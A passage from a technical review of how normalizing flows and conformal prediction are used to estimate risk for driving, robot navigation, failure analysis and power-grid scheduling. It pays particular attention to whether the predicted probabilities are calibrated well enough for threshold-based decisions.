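Four studies have used flows on problems of this kind. *TrajFlow* (Kosieradzki and Choi, 2025) predicted which parts of the road or pavement other people and vehicles will occupy. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) estimated how often an automated driving system would crash. *Rare Event Modeling with Self-Regularized Normalizing Flows* (Dawson, Tran and colleagues, 2025) looked for the hidden causes of rare failures. *Data-Driven Conditional Flexibility Index* (Wedemeyer, Cramer and colleagues, 2026) used a flow to schedule power plants.

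| Study | Conditional flow? | Calibration tested? | Decisions tested? | Real outcomes used in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosieradzki and Choi | Yes, on past motion | No | No | Recorded positions, but no collisions |
| De Gelder and colleagues | No | No | No | Recorded lane changes, but simulated collisions |
| Dawson and colleagues | Only on a label for each part of the data | No | No | Recorded drone and airline failures |
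| Wedemeyer and colleagues | Yes, on recent output and, in some versions, time | Only on artificial data | Yes | Renewable output calculated from weather records, in a simulated grid |

Kosieradzki and Choi's flow uses past motion to predict the density of a person's or vehicle's position at a given future time. On drone recordings of traffic at an intersection, its samples had a root-mean-square error of 1.14 meters, compared with 1.16 for the best of six competing models. The flow also had the best continuous ranked probability score, but that score combines calibration and sharpness, so it doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities were right.

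These densities are hard for a planner to use to limit risk, because each one describes a single moment. Suppose the risk of a collision is 0.0004 at each of ten moments. The risk over the whole period could be as low as 0.0004, if the same possible paths cause a collision at every moment, or as high as 0.004, if different paths do. The braking threshold of 0.001 lies between these values, so the densities don't determine whether the planner should brake. A version of the flow that predicted whole paths could be used to estimate the risk over the whole period, but its error on the intersection data was larger, at 1.47 meters.

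Kosieradzki and Choi also add the densities from the different moments into one map, then divide the map by its highest value. The most likely place on the map therefore always scores 1, whether the chance of finding a car there is 50% or 0.5%. These scores can rank places, but a planner can't compare them with C/L.

**Crash rates.** In the TNO study, x describes a car cutting in on a highway. It consists of both cars' forward speeds, the sideways speed of the car changing lanes and the distance between them. The estimated crash probability is

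∫ R(x) p(x) dx

where R(x) is 1 if a simulated driver crashes in situation x and 0 otherwise. Only the density in the situations that cause crashes affects the result, and these are rare.

De Gelder and colleagues fitted a flow to up to 2,916 recorded cut-ins and compared it with kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian around every recorded case and averages them. The flow generally gave held-out cases a higher likelihood. But for cases at the edges of the data, the kernel estimate was better with 40% of the data or less, and about equal with more.

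The kernel estimate of the crash probability was still about 40 times the flow's on average. If one method gave 0.004 and the other 0.0001, they would lead to opposite decisions at a threshold of 0.001. The flow's tail may be too light, but the kernel method may also exaggerate the tail, because each of its Gaussians spreads some probability beyond the recorded data. The researchers didn't know the true crash rate, so they couldn't determine which estimate was closer.

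**Rare failures.** Dawson and colleagues had very few recorded failures. Their flow models the hidden causes x of what happened, and its input c is a label that distinguishes normal operation from five random resamples of the failure data. After training the flow on all of these together, they search for the label that best fits the failure data as a whole. By calling the resulting flow "calibrated", they mean that the label was tuned this way, not that the stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

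In one test, the flow trained on ten normal drone flights and one failed flight. On a second failed flight, it achieved a higher evidence lower bound (a lower limit on the log-probability of the data) than the competing methods, with 7.55 per dimension compared with 6.65 for an ensemble.

They also studied the crisis of December 2022 in which Southwest Airlines canceled more than 16,000 flights. The flow inferred a growing shortage of aircraft in Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix over the first four days. Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but nearly half of the aircraft bound for them passed through Denver or Chicago, where the weather was severe. The airline's aircraft positions aren't public, so the researchers couldn't check the inferred shortage directly.

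This kind of flow describes the likely conditions given a failure, but choosing an action requires the probability of failure given the conditions. Suppose 80% of failures happen on icy days and 10% of days are icy. By Bayes' rule, a failure is eight times as likely on an icy day as on an average day. The risk on an icy day still depends on the overall failure rate. It is 0.08% if the overall rate is 0.01%, and 8% if the overall rate is 1%. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't estimate the risk of failure.

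**Power grids.** Wedemeyer and colleagues used a conditional flow to decide how much the conventional power plants in a simplified German grid should produce. The outcome x is the renewable output in three areas. Like Fang and colleagues, they formed regions from all latent codes up to a given length, then looked for the schedule that works throughout the largest such region. If the flow is correct, the region's probability is a lower bound on the chance that the schedule will work, because the schedule may also work for some outcomes outside the region.

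The flows were trained on data from 2013 to 2017, and the schedules were tested on data from 2018. The flows' regions were compared with simple boxes around a predicted output.

| Region used to choose the schedule | Schedules that worked |
|---|---|
| Box around the previous hour's output | 71% |
| Flow given the previous hour's output | 71% |
| Flow also given the hour of the day | 89% |
| Flow also given the hour and the date | 91% |
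| Box around the prediction of that last flow | 90% |

In about 3% of cases, no schedule could have worked, because there was too much or too little renewable power. The time of day made the largest difference, since it helps predict when solar output will rise or fall. All three flows reproduced the overall distribution of output about equally well, so testing that distribution wouldn't have shown which flow would lead to the best schedules.

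In the last row, a plain box around the central prediction did nearly as well as the flow's own region, which suggests that most of the benefit came from a better central prediction. The best flow's regions had an average stated probability of only 56%, although 91% of schedules worked. This shows that the lower bound can be too loose to be useful, but it doesn't prove that the flow was wrong. The study covered only three regions because the optimization took too long for larger grids.

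### Does better calibration lead to better plans?

None of these four studies checked whether predicted risks matched how often harm occurred when someone acted on them. The gap extends beyond flows. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) found no systematic comparison of this kind for robots that plan their movements under a limit on collision probability.

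They warn that overconfident predictions lead to collisions, while underconfident ones can make a robot freeze because every path looks dangerous. Extreme underconfidence can instead make a dangerous path look safe, which they call probability dilution. Suppose a robot is heading for the place where a pedestrian is most likely to be, and a collision occurs if the two come within half a meter of each other. If the predicted standard deviation is half a meter in each direction, the predicted risk is 39%. If it is 12 meters, the predicted risk is 0.09%, which is below the 0.1% threshold, so the robot keeps going.

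The best evidence that calibration improves plans comes from Gaussian predictors, not flows. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) trained four kinds of network to predict pedestrians' movements in four sets of recordings. They trained each network once with the usual negative log-likelihood and once with a loss designed for calibration. The new loss in effect builds the latent-norm test into training and also penalizes errors in the predicted center.

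A simulated robot then used the predictions to cross the recorded crowds. The new loss improved calibration in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The robot reached its goal more often in ten comparisons, equally often in one and less often in five. On average, the share of runs in which it reached its goal rose from 83% to 86%, and the share with a collision fell from 15% to 13%.

In one comparison, the average position error almost tripled, from 1.14 to 3.25 meters, but the calibration error fell by more than half and successful runs rose from 80% to 91%. The robot took about twice as long to reach its goal. This suggests that calibration can matter more to a planner than the accuracy of the prediction's center, at least when delay does little harm.

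However, each comparison used only 44 to 108 scenarios, so a change of a few percentage points may reflect two or three runs. The researchers also tuned the training settings for the new loss but kept the original settings for the old one, which may have favored the new loss.

The study doesn't test small risks either, because its planner allowed a collision probability of up to 0.2 at each step, 200 times the threshold used here. The planner estimated that probability by multiplying the predicted density at the robot's position by the collision area, about half a square meter. For a round Gaussian with a standard deviation above 63 centimeters, this estimate stays below 0.2 even at the center. For predictions that wide, the robot relied on a fixed minimum distance from the predicted center and on a penalty for getting close to it.

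### Acting on a region instead

Another approach is to choose actions using a conformal region, which has guaranteed average coverage, instead of the density. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that these regions contain all the information needed by someone who wants a high probability of doing at least reasonably well, rather than the best average result. The rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the region is least bad.

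For the braking decision, the natural coverage is 1 − C/L, or 99.9%. The car brakes if the region contains any collisions and keeps going otherwise. Among 10,000 cars, about 10 outcomes should fall outside their regions, so this rule should lead to at most about 10 collisions.

However, the guarantee covers all 10,000 cars, not just those that keep going. If only 100 of the regions are free of collisions, all 10 misses could be among those 100 cars, which would give them a 10% risk.

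A region also doesn't show how probability is spread inside it. If it contains a possible collision, the car brakes whether the risk is 0.0001 or 0.9. With a density, the car could keep going when the risk is 0.0001. A density also works for any risk threshold, whereas a planner that uses regions needs a separate one for each threshold, such as when it allows a higher risk of scraping a mirror than of injuring a pedestrian.

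The planner in *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) needed collision probabilities to decide which obstacles should get the most computation, but the conformal method supplied only a radius around each prediction and the probability that the outcome falls within it. The planner therefore assumed a circular Gaussian that matched that probability. If the radius is 2.15 meters and the coverage is 90%, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 meter and puts only 0.03% of outcomes more than 4 meters from the prediction. The conformal guarantee allows up to 10% of outcomes to be that far away, so the small probability comes entirely from the Gaussian assumption.

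Achieving the desired coverage at each moment does not ensure the same coverage over a whole path. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a Gaussian model of highway traffic, aiming for the desired average coverage at each future moment separately. If the coverage is 95% at each of ten moments, up to half of all cars could leave their regions at least once. Regions for the whole path would avoid this, but they would have to be larger.

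Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that correcting regions after training doesn't improve the underlying predictions and uses up data that may be scarce. They prefer to build calibration into training, though this provides no coverage guarantee.

Latent recalibration keeps the density, but its guarantee is too loose for rare harms. In the earlier example with 1,000 calibration cases, the probability inside a corrected region could be wrong by up to half a percentage point, which is five times the risk the braking rule allows.
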